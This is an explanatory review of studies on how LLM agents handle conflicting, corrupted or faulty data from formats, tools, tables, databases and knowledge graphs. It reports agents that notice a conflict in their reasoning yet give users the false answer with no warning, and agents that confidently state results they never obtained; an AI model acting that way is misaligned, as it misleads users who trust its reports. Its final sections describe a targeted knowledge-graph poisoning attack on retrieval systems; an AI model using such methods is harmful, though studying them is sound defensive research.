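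A cleaner comparison presents the same data both ways. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026), five models judged 60 scenarios from sensor readings in a table and in prose. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.600 with the table and 0.761 with the prose. The other four showed no significant difference, and three scored slightly higher with the table. Table notation seems to matter even less. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found little overall difference in accuracy between Markdown and HTML.

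Eliav tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on invented facts in four formats. Recall stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments). Beyond that, format could change accuracy by up to 48 percentage points, but no format was consistently best. An agent that receives a few database rows is reading far less text than that. If a current model follows the wrong source with so little text, misreading is a less likely cause than it was for the small models of 2025.

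### What carries over to current models and real data

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and none of it from the strongest models of late 2026. *Format as a Prior* found a preference for prose, but that doesn't reliably predict what those models would do, since even Qwen3-8B no longer showed the preference when the test changed. Sensitivity to format is more likely to carry over, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Luna also showed it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Carletti and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were consistently less biased, but the largest they tested had only 32 billion parameters. To learn how an agent treats tables and text, a developer would have to test that agent on its own data.

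Real disagreements between formats are also less clear-cut than most of the ones in these experiments. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, compared answers from Wikipedia's tables with answers from Wikidata. One gave Dakar's elevation as 22 metres and the other as 10, perhaps because they refer to different places in the city. For the finale of *Designated Survivor*, the table gave a date in May 2018 and Wikidata gave one in June 2019, because the series returned for another season. For *Chariots of Fire*, the table gave the year 1981 and Wikidata gave six exact release dates in different countries.

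An agent that chooses one value in such cases, whether by format or by anything else, may discard a correct answer. Both values may also be correct for Marie-France de Rose, who could have been a provincial deputy and a member of the European Parliament at different times. Reporting both values is often the best response in these cases, and this behaviour is easier to change than the preference for one value. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models reported both values more often after the attention intervention, and also when both sources were in the same format. Schuster and colleagues likewise put their conflicting sources in identical tables, so the visible difference is the source's name rather than the format.

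## What do agents do when a tool returns false information?

The experiments on format gave models two contradictory sources side by side. An agent that queries a database or a search engine often gets a single answer, which it can check only against what it learned in training. Researchers study this case with corrupted returns, which are tool results they have altered to be false. Agents often repeat these results, even on questions they answer correctly without the tool, and they rarely tell the user about the conflict. It is less clear how much of this is bad judgment, because trusting a tool is usually the right policy.

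### Early evidence from ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news stories and facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered once from memory and once with a passage in its prompt. The researchers had changed the answer in the passage by a chosen amount. Doses, for example, ranged from a tenth of the true figure to ten times it.

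When the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. Zhang cites a figure of more than 60% from this benchmark, which applies only to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The other four models were between 31% and 53%. The paper also reports a "context bias" of only 30.4% for GPT-4o. For every model, the context bias is half the rate at which it followed the wrong passage, which is what would happen if the denominator also included an equal number of cases in which only the passage was right.

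When the passage was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models used the passage 79% to 90% of the time, so ignoring the passages would also have been a poor policy.

Models were more likely to reject a large error than a small one. GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, although the correct figure was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when given a passage with that figure, but answered 20 mg when the passage said 300 mg. Models were also less likely to follow the passage when they had assigned a higher probability to their own answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, their tendency to follow the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

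*Tools Fail* (2024) tested models with a calculator that silently gave wrong results, and found that adding to the prompt could get them to treat its answers as possibly wrong. ClashEval's models could only read the text they were given, whereas an agent can search again or redo a calculation, so it might catch more errors.

### Corrupted searches, summaries and calculations

Yang, Song and colleagues, in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this with 14 models and three tools.

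The first tool was web search, which agents used to answer 418 factual questions. They wrote their own queries, and each returned up to five results. Before the agent saw the results, another model rewrote them to support a false answer chosen in advance. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, the false answer was plausible in some runs (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor), unrelated in others ("11"), and invented in others ("Teslan Fengrave").

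The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate language model that the agent could ask to read a document. The agent had to summarise scientific papers and novels, but it received only the sub-agent's five-sentence summaries of them. One corrupted summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design behind most language models, said that the design uses convolution instead of attention. Other summaries kept all the true claims and added a false one.

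The third was a code executor, which ran Python programs that the agent wrote to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a fixed factor, between 1.01 and 2 for plausible errors and between 2.01 and 101 for large ones. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign. None of these tools is a database, but like a query result, the executor's output is often just a number with no source.

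The two main measures are:

Adoption rate = runs whose final answer contains the false content / runs in which the false content reached the agent

Override rate = the same ratio, counting only items that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool

Suppose a false answer reaches an agent on 100 questions, 55 of which it can answer without searching. It repeats the false answer on 31 of those 55 and on 37 of the other 45. Its adoption rate is 68/100, or 68%, and its override rate is 31/55, or about 56%. These figures are close to the averages that Yang and colleagues found for search:

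| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption, plausible errors | Override, plausible errors | Adoption, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (large error) |

In the worked example, the agent repeats the false answer on 82% of the questions it can't answer alone, compared with 56% of those it can, so knowing the answer gives some protection in search. With the code executor, the adoption and override rates are almost equal, so being able to solve a problem makes little difference to whether a model accepts a wrong solution.

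The averages for the executor combine very different results from different models. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided but had override rates of 49% to 60%. Muse Glimmer 30B, which was about as good at arithmetic, had an override rate of only 4.7%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's was 7.1%. Both were less careful with search. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model there, and it still adopted plausible errors 41.1% of the time.

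The search experiment also made errors hard to catch. The rewritten results omitted the true answer, kept the original websites' domains, and gave the same false answer however often the agent searched. An agent that ran a second query would have found another familiar site that seemed to confirm the first.

#### Stronger models and longer tasks

The team gave a subset of 90 search questions to four stronger models. Adoption rates were 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. Their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%, well below the 56.4% average for the 14 models. This test was much smaller, with one attempt per question. Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, has a 95% interval of about 14% to 55%. The results still show that the problem extends beyond small models, although all four models are older than the strongest models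 of late 2026.

Override rates varied on longer tasks. Three models averaged 47.3% on questions that required several facts, and seven models averaged 21.4% on arithmetic problems written as short stories.

The highest figure, 91.9%, overstates the problem because it came from multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read. Without the sub-agent's report, the models answered an average of 40.3% correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. It is sensible for a model to drop a guess in favour of a report from a sub-agent that has read the document, even if the report turns out to be false.

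Errors from different tools also combined in a set of 54 tasks, where six models had to look up a fact, through either search or a sub-agent, and then use it in a calculation. The models were right more than 98% of the time when both tools returned true results. Accuracy fell to about 20% with search and 26% with a sub-agent when both tools returned plausible errors.

### Which errors do agents catch?

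Agents were better at rejecting answers of the wrong kind than false answers of the right kind. In search runs, they accepted an unrelated answer, such as "11" for a chancellor, 12.6% of the time, but accepted an invented answer, such as "Teslan Fengrave", which looks like a person's name, 36.9% of the time. A database often rejects values of the wrong kind already, because a population column won't accept a name, so the errors that remain are the ones agents find hardest to reject.

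The sign of a number was an even stronger clue that it was false. Agents adopted the executor's false output 14.7% of the time when its sign was wrong and 56.3% of the time when its sign was right. The 35.5% average in the table is roughly midway between these rates, so it understates how often agents accept a wrong number that looks normal.

Adoption also varied by operation, from 13.0% for addition to 57.1% for logarithms. Among errors with the correct sign, it was 20.5% for addition and 64.4% for multiplication. A model can estimate a sum almost immediately, while a product or a logarithm takes more work, so agents probably catch the errors they can detect without doing the whole calculation.

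Yang and colleagues compared factual questions whose answers never change, change slowly, or change quickly. Adoption rose from 59.7% for the unchanging facts to 76.6% for the fast-changing ones. This is sensible, since an agent's own knowledge of a recent fact may be out of date. But the override rate was about the same in all three groups, between 53% and 57%. When models knew the answer, they were no more likely to keep it for a permanent fact than for a temporary one. For example, all 14 models could say without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a corrupted search.

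### The same falsehood from a tool and from a user

To find out whether the tool itself made false content persuasive, the researchers gave six models the same kinds of errors in three ways: as the result of a tool call, as something the user had found, and as text under the heading "Context". The mean adoption rates were:

| Content | Tool call | User | Context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
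| Sub-agent's summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor's output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

For the executor, GPT-5.4 mini adopted 48.8% of false outputs from its own tool call but none of those that a user supplied. Search results and summaries didn't show the same pattern, as they should have if tool results simply carried more authority than other text. Gemma 4 31B adopted false search results more often when a user supplied them (83.7%) than when they came from its own tool call (66.0%).

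A more likely explanation is that the executor changed how the models approached the problem. The instructions for those runs were to solve the problem with the tool, so a model could write a short program and copy the output without ever doing the sum. A model that received only a user's number had a reason to do the arithmetic itself. Most of the six were very good at arithmetic and would then see that the number was wrong. In the tool runs, the agent had also written the program, so if the program was correct, it had good reason to expect a correct output.

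Yang and colleagues acknowledge that access to tools and the structure of the conversation varied along with the presentation, so their comparison can't separate these causes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) is more tightly controlled. It keeps the question and the wrong answer fixed, and presents the answer as a user's unsupported claim, a user's report of what a tool returned, or an actual tool result. The wrong answer's influence varied with both the model and the source, which is further evidence against a single rule for how much authority tools have.

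Tests that put false text in a prompt can badly mislead developers about how a model handles false tool results. A model that rejected 98% of a user's wrong sums might still accept 40% of the wrong sums its code executor returns.

### Conflicts that agents notice but don't report

Agents usually react when a tool reports an error, but they are less likely to notice false data. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials. Agents recognised a problem 91.3% of the time when they received an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when they received a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any fault, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they detected the wrong value. Two models also reacted when *AgentAbstain* removed a verification tool that the instructions required. GPT-5.5 said that the tool was unavailable,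 and Claude Opus 4.7 offered the user three ways to proceed.

Silent errors get less attention. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that in 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool, the agent ended by confidently stating a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted the bad data as soon as it received it, before it had retried anything or lost track of its goal.

Agents sometimes notice an error and accept it anyway. With the code executor, nearly every model that Yang and colleagues tested made more tool calls when the output was false than when it was true, which suggests that the models were trying to resolve a discrepancy. The reasoning text that some models write before answering gives more direct evidence. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B gave a plausible but false output as its final answer in 355 executor runs and never warned the user. Its final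 reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of those runs and contained the correct value in 259.

The pattern was weaker for other models. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% of its adopting runs with the executor and 14.6% of those with search. OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and often not even that, so some conflicts may have been hidden. But the researchers also counted remarks about rounding, formatting and failed execution as conflicts, so not every conflict they counted concerned the false value.

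Agents rarely warned users. Across search and the code executor, 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content (1,085 of 25,659) included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse, which warned users in 53.3% of the search runs where it repeated false content. Without Muse, the overall rate was 1.5%.

The prompts can't fully explain this silence. They required a short answer on the last line, but agents could state any doubts above it, as Muse did. Repeating a false number with a warning is still a mistake, but the warning gives the user a reason to check. Anyone who reads only Qwen3-30B's final answer sees the wrong number and no sign that the model had also worked out the right one.

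### When a tool is worse than no tool

*Don't Blindly Trust It* tests whether agents would have done better without the tool, which adoption rates don't measure. It compares agents that have the same instructions, available actions and step limit, and differ only in whether the tool returns true results, misleading results or no evidence.

The main test used questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Its score, F1, measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 100. The other rows here give the percentage of correct answers:

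| Task and model | True results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the misled agent did much worse than the agent without evidence. These scores also show how reliable a tool needs to be. Let T, N and M be the scores with true, no and misleading results, and suppose that a tool misleads the agent throughout a fraction q of its tasks. Using the tool is better than having no evidence when

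q < (T − N) / (T − M)

For Qwen2.5-7B on the Wikipedia questions, the limit is 56%. For GPT-4o it is 21%, because GPT-4o can answer more of the questions correctly without the tool, so false results can turn more right answers into wrong ones. A better model can therefore need a more reliable tool before the tool is worth using.

In the main condition, though, the misleading results were genuine paragraphs about something other than what the agent had asked for, rather than false statements. GPT-4o then took an average of 7.81 steps out of a maximum of 8, which suggests that it kept looking for relevant material until it ran out of steps. The 11.0% score on checking claims also suggests this, since random guessing among the three possible verdicts would be right about a third of the time. Much of the collapse probably came from agents never reaching a usable answer, rather than believing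 something untrue.

Two other conditions are closer to ordinary errors. When search returned only pages that were on a related topic but lacked the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, less than half its score with no evidence. In the calculator test, the tool returned whole numbers that were off by about 10%, and these false results again led to lower scores than no results. The test was a pilot with 100 problems and one small model, but it is the most direct evidence that a false result can be worse than none.

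A single bad result did far less damage. When the first search was misleading and later ones were normal, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1, close to its score with true results throughout. This is more encouraging for an agent that can query several independent sources than for one that depends on a single table, where every query about the same row returns the same error.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* also found that expressing doubt was a poor sign that an agent would act carefully. Runs in which Qwen2.5-7B expressed more uncertainty after its first search were more likely to fail. As with the reasoning that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent could notice a problem and still not act on it.

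### Do stronger models defer more?

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) found that they do. Its agents had to assign each scientific paper to one of 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item using its content and its links to other items, in this case citations. The researchers didn't corrupt the network's predictions, so its mistakes were ordinary errors.

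An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on how similar a paper was to its neighbours. Agreement rose with model size, from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The agents could also request a score indicating when the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the largest model stopped after one tool call, so it never combined the prediction with that score.

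This deference, which Wang and Vemuri call blind, looks fairly sensible given their own figures. Among papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the network was right 71% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model working alone was right 42% of the time. Among papers whose neighbours mostly differed, the network was right 30% of the time and the model 16%. A model whose answers are seldom better than its tool's should usually agree with the tool. The smallest working model agreed less often and lost accuracy as a result. So did two models from other families, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, which agreed with the network 53% and 60% of the time and scored 32% and 36%, while the network scored 49%.

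The paper also reports that the accuracy lost through deference grew with model size, reaching 22 percentage points in one group of papers. That figure compares the agent with a hypothetical selector that knows which of three agents was right about each paper. One of the three had a different tool, which listed the subjects of neighbouring papers and did better than the network in that group. The deferring agent didn't have that tool, so it couldn't have made the better choice. It is fairer to criticise the agent for not consulting the warning score.

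Yang and colleagues found roughly the opposite trend. Qwen3-30B adopted 81.9% of plausible errors in search and 52.2% with the code executor, while the larger Qwen3-235B adopted 75.7% and 37.9%. The larger Gemma 4 model and GPT-5.4 mini also adopted fewer search errors than the smaller models in their families. GPT-OSS-120B was one exception, accepting slightly more false calculations than GPT-OSS-20B.

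The two findings are compatible because one study measured how often models agree with a tool, including when the tool is right, while the other measured only how often they adopt false content. The studies also tested models of different sizes. As models grow from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, they may mainly get better at using a tool's output, which raises agreement. The larger models in the other study can already do that, and their additional knowledge lets them recognise some errors. Nobody has tested this explanation by running one family of models, from the smallest to the largest, on both kinds of task.

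### Why do agents accept false results?

One common explanation is that developers train models to use tools that work, so models would rarely see a wrong result and would learn to treat whatever a tool returns as the answer. This is plausible, but no experiment has compared models trained from the start with reliable tools to models trained from the start with unreliable ones. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who gave three models a little extra training on successful runs with correct search results. The rate at which the models adopted errors rose by 12 points in one, fell by 6 in another and hardly changed in the third.

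The evidence doesn't fit the stronger explanation that training makes models defer to any tool. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) had models answer questions from memory and with tools, then asked them to resolve any disagreement. GPT-4o wrongly chose the tool's answer in 41.7% of the cases where its memory was right, and wrongly chose its memory in 41.9% of the cases where the tool was right. These figures contradict the paper's own argument that a model must accept tool outputs as they are.

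Benchmarks may also contribute. Yang and colleagues point out that most tests of tool use check whether an agent picks the right tool and calls it correctly, on the assumption that the result is true. A developer who tunes a model for such tests has no incentive to make it sceptical and might even make it less so. This description of the tests is accurate, but their effect on models is still conjecture.

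There is better evidence that agents behave as if they must produce an answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested attaching warnings to suspect tool results. The agents' stated confidence fell and many mentioned the warning, yet 70.1% of their answers were wrong. Telling them that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer reduced this to 18.2%. At least in that setting, much of the problem was what the agents thought they were allowed to say, rather than a failure to see the warning.

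The remaining explanation is that deference is reasonable. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of sum right 90% of the time, and a code executor gets it right 99.9% of the time. When they disagree, the probability that the executor is right is about

(0.1 × 0.999) / (0.1 × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.99

Given these odds, a model should accept the executor's answer. The executor in the experiment was always wrong, but the instructions did not include this fact. Some results support this explanation directly. Agents deferred more on recent facts and difficult operations, and ClashEval's models deferred less when they were confident or when the error was large.

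The calculation assumes that the model is wrong fairly often, which isn't true for easy sums. If both the model and the executor are right 99.9% of the time, a disagreement is almost no evidence of which one is wrong, and the agent should do the sum again another way. A model also shouldn't need a tool to know that Laika orbited the Earth before Albert II. Even a model that is 99% sure of its tool loses very little by telling the user that its own calculation gave a different number, so the missing warnings are the hardest of the experiments' findings to defend as good judgment.

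## What happens when a table or knowledge graph contains errors?

In the experiments on corrupted returns, researchers usually falsified all the relevant data a tool returned. Real tables more often contain a few bad values among many good ones, and the good values can reveal the bad ones. If a taxi ride ends before it starts, one of the two times must be wrong, no matter who published the table. Such errors should be easier to catch than a single false number, such as the 2 for Monowi, but models miss many of them and often mishandle the ones they find.

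### Ordinary faults in tables

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 53 questions about real tables from fields such as health, education and business. Experts cleaned each table, then wrote programs that damaged up to a tenth of its rows in one of five ways. The programs deleted values, inserted placeholders such as 9999, inserted extremes such as a resting heart rate of 220, mixed formats ("22 lbs" and "weight = 22"), or made cells contradict each other. Each question had one correct answer, which a model could reach only by repairing the damage or leaving out the affected rows. For example, a model could work out a missing body mass index from height and weight, but had to drop a taxi ride with a negative fare.

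The instructions named all five faults and told the models to look out for them. With the ability to run Python code, three of the stronger models gave the exact answer in these percentages of cases:

| Table | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 98.1 | 84.9 |
| Mixed formats | 79.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Extreme values | 83.3 | 60.4 | 64.6 |
| Missing values | 50.9 | 37.7 | 73.6 |
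| Placeholders | 54.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Contradictions | 41.1 | 30.4 | 44.6 |

On the clean tables, o4-mini answered every question correctly, so it could do the calculations. Contradictions were the hardest fault for all three models, probably because programs process them without an error. A program may stop with an error when it tries to average "22 lbs" and 22, which alerts the agent, but it will average an impossible journey time like any other number.

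Gu and colleagues found that running code also let models apply routine fixes, such as deleting every incomplete row, without working out what was wrong. This works when deletion is the right fix. With code, o4-mini was right in 67.6% of the cases where it had to drop rows, but in only 44.8% of those where it had to recover a value from other cells. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.7% and 31.4%.

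#### Finding an error and handling it

These models are now old, but newer ones have the same difficulty. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, separated the task of finding errors from that of handling them. Human reviewers went through 154 of RADAR's damaged tables, identified the errors that affected each answer and decided how to fix them. The models then answered the same questions from the damaged table, from a copy with those errors marked, and from a repaired copy. With the marked copy, the instructions were to correct each marked value if the table supported a correction and otherwise to leave out its row. The percentages of correct answers with code were:

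| Model | Damaged | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, though the statistical uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero. Repairing them added another 39 to 59 points. The marks may account for some of this gap, because they put text into columns of numbers and a program has to remove it before calculating anything. But even with the errors marked, a model still has to choose what to use in place of the wrong values, and these models often chose badly.

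Models were also unreliable at finding the errors. Zhang and colleagues moved the faulty rows around in 60 of the tables to see whether models still found them. This didn't change the correct answers. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found every relevant faulty row in 43.9% of cases when those rows were near the top of the table and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. The other two models also did better with errors near the bottom, and all three did better when the faulty rows were close together. With code, the effects were smaller and could have been due to chance.

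A simple remedy is to have the model inspect several shuffled copies of the table. Qwen Plus found every relevant error in 78.7% of tables after reading five shuffled copies, compared with 58.9% after reading the original order five times. But it also raised false alarms, reporting at least one faulty row in 10 of the 13 tables where no error affected the answer.

Finding every error didn't guarantee a correct answer either. With shuffled copies and detailed repair instructions, Qwen Plus found every relevant error in 111 tables but answered 39 of the questions about them wrongly. Across five models, the full procedure raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points over an ordinary agent with code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest accuracy, 67.7%, on a set that included undamaged tables.

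### Do models tell the user about the fault?

Some faults have no repair, and the right response is to say so. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TabularMath*, turned school-style maths problems into tables and made 1,000 of them impossible to answer. In half they removed a value that the question needed, and in the other half they added a value that contradicted another. They then measured how often models declined to answer:

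| Model | Missing value | Contradictory values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | 82.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 80.2% | 21.1% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 65.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.0% | 28.2% |

GPT-4 answered almost four in five of the contradictory questions without flagging the contradiction. The prompt had warned that tables might contain omissions. That warning describes missing values better than contradictions, so it may have widened the gap between GPT-4's results on the two.

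Every model also did worse on sound tables when the prompt told it to look for problems. A high score on the faulty tables can be misleading too. The small model Qwen2.5 3B declined 79.2% of the questions with missing values and 69.6% of those with contradictions, but Tian and colleagues attribute such scores from small models to a habit of rejecting most questions, including sound ones.

Models that aren't warned about errors in a table often fail to mention them when they answer. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and four smaller models in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* When the models calculated sums and averages from tables with missing values, they mentioned the gaps in roughly half of their answers. They mentioned duplicate entries less often. The prompt stated that each question had only one correct answer, which may have discouraged caveats. Still,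 a user who receives a total with no mention of gaps will probably assume that it covers all the data.

The errors in these studies are all visible in the table itself, as an empty cell, an implausible number or a contradiction. Models would presumably detect a false value even less often if it were plausible and consistent with the rest of the table.

### Agents that work with databases

The faulty-table studies gave models the whole table, but an agent working with a large database usually sees only the rows its query returns. Those rows may not include the one that would expose an error. A direct test would plant false or outdated rows in a working database, ask ordinary questions and count how often the agent noticed. A search found no published tests of this kind. *STALE* (2026) covers the related problem of whether agents can tell that their own stored memories are no longer valid.

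The closest evidence on databases comes from *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), a conference paper released in November 2026. It tests how well agents can trace an error after someone has pointed out its effects. In one case, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the expected $127 million, and no software reports a failure. The cause is three steps upstream, where a faulty date rule supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The agent can inspect tables, queries, logs and incident reports, and must name the object at fault.

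Seven commercial models attempted 64 such tasks twice each and found the cause 48% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at 68.8%, followed by Kimi K3 at 64.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 63.3%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 19.5%. These figures probably overstate how many errors an agent would trace without being alerted, because it would first have to notice that $124 million was wrong.

Some of the faults in *DataTrace* were in the data and others in the queries that process it. Stronger models were better at locating duplicate keys, wrongly joined tables and errors in date limits, but deleted values stayed hard for all of them. GPT-4 noticed most missing values in the study by Tian and colleagues, but there the gap was in the row that the question asked about, whereas a *DataTrace* agent starts from a wrong result downstream and has to trace it back to the gap.

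#### Right answers without evidence

Kwok and colleagues also checked whether agents had looked at the evidence for their answers. For each task, let P be the set of objects on a reference path from the cause towards the visible problem, and let V be the set of objects that the agent inspected. The agent's coverage is

|V ∩ P| / |P|

The researchers counted a correct answer as unsupported if coverage was below 1/2. In the revenue case, P contains the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue table. An agent that inspected all three has a coverage of 1, while one that inspected only one and guessed correctly has a coverage of 1/3.

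On average, 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported. All 75 unsupported answers were among the 326 correct answers on tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message. On tasks where the data was silently wrong, all 105 correct answers had enough coverage. Agents apparently sometimes guessed from the wording of an error message, but investigated when there was none. False rows usually produce no error message, so this is mildly reassuring about the cases that agents do solve. However, coverage is an imperfect measure because the grader accepts only one path per task and doesn't check whether the agent used what it inspected.

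Agents can also fail because they lack access to the data. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) examined an agent's attempts to diagnose real database incidents. The agent had no permission to query the live database, so it had to infer the state of individual rows from logs. It repeatedly reached wrong explanations that fitted everything it had seen. In four incidents, however, the agent could already access the information that would have refuted its explanation, so better access alone wouldn't have fixed every failure.

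It may be easier to catch errors before they enter the database. Zhang's position paper recommends validating data because a data system can't eliminate defective inputs and must usually limit the harm from them instead. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes a system for loading scientific tables in which a model proposes each step, ordinary code verifies and executes it, and people decide what enters the database. None of nine planted errors passed silently. In every run, the code also matched 45.4 million values in the database against the source files, which checks that the values were preserved but not that they are true.

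### False facts in a knowledge graph

Public knowledge graphs such as Wikidata accept edits from users, so someone could plant false facts in one. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this would affect four systems that answer questions from a graph. These systems retrieve triples instead of documents and can give more than one answer to a question.

The researchers used two question sets, WebQSP (1,628 questions) and the harder CWQ (3,531). Each question came with an extract of about 4,200 triples from Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge graph. The simulated attacker could add at most 20 triples per question, about 0.5% of the extract, and couldn't change or delete existing ones. The attacker didn't know the correct answer or how the system worked internally. The added triples linked the subject of the question to five plausible wrong answers, and they used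 only names and relations already in the graph, so an unfamiliar name wouldn't reveal them.

For comparison, the researchers also added 20 triples that they had altered at random, which are closer to accidental errors. They scored the answers with a version of F1 suited to questions with several correct answers. If P is the share of the system's answers that are correct and R is the share of the correct answers that the system gives, then for each question

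F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| System and question set | No false triples | Random false triples | Targeted false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.34 | 67.38 | 38.06 |
| RoG, CWQ | 54.86 | 49.83 | 36.45 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.94 | 66.06 | 50.22 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 49.74 | 47.38 | 41.82 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 71.07 | 70.11 | 63.94 |
| GCR, CWQ | 52.31 | 50.02 | 46.93 |
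| G-retriever, WebQSP | 52.39 | 52.20 | 46.31 |

Random false triples reduced F1 by no more than about 5 points, while the same number of targeted ones reduced RoG's F1 on WebQSP by 32 points. The damage therefore depends mostly on whether the errors lie on the route from a question to a plausible answer. An estimate of a graph's overall error rate would not reflect this difference, because 20 triples hardly affect the rate in either case.

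RoG's score fell mainly because it gave wrong answers alongside right ones. On WebQSP, the share of its answers that were correct fell from 74% to 34%, while the share of correct answers it found fell only from 76% to 64%. One question asked which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. Before the attack, RoG answered Spanish, one of five accepted answers for Chile. Afterwards it answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. The proportion of questions with a perfect list of answers fell from 45.8% to 8.9%, but the proportion with at least one correct answer fell only from 85.9% to 75.6%. A user who saw the whole list might notice a problem, but an agent that took only the first answer would not.

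#### From retrieval to the answer

Zhao and colleagues traced the false triples through two of the systems, RoG and SubgraphRAG. The systems retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of the attacked questions. This is unsurprising, since the retrievers select for relevance and the attacker had made the triples relevant. The language model then rejected some of them. In the question about Chile, for example, RoG had also retrieved Portuguese and Dutch but left them out of its answer. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer to only about half of the questions for which it had retrieved a false triple. When the output did include false answers, they usually made up a large part of it.

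GCR was far more resistant than RoG. The paper suggests that this is because GCR's graph-trained model only proposes answers, and a general-purpose model then chooses among them. That can't be the whole explanation, because RoG's F1 score still fell by 36% under attack in a separate test where its final model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same one GCR used. GCR's score fell by 10%. The difference probably has more to do with what each system gives its final model to choose from.

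#### Are better graph reasoners easier to mislead?

That test covered six final models, all working from the same retrieved triples. The model trained specifically on the graph scored highest without an attack but lost the most under attack, 32.3 points. Llama 2 7B scored lowest without an attack and lost 18.2 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are also more sensitive to false triples. This is probably because reasoning over a graph means following links, and a model that does this more reliably will also follow false links more reliably. A model trained to answer from a graph may also rely less on its general knowledge, and so be less likely to notice that Italian isn't the language of Chile.

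The evidence for this is weak, because the same percentage reduction removes more points from a higher score. A 45% reduction takes 32 points from a score of 70.3 but only 18 from a score of 41.0, which is close to what the best and worst models lost. The best model lost 46% of its score, the worst 44% and the other four between 36% and 43%, with no clear trend. The attack did remove nearly all the benefit of specialised training, cutting the graph-trained model's lead over GPT-4 from 9 points to less than 1.

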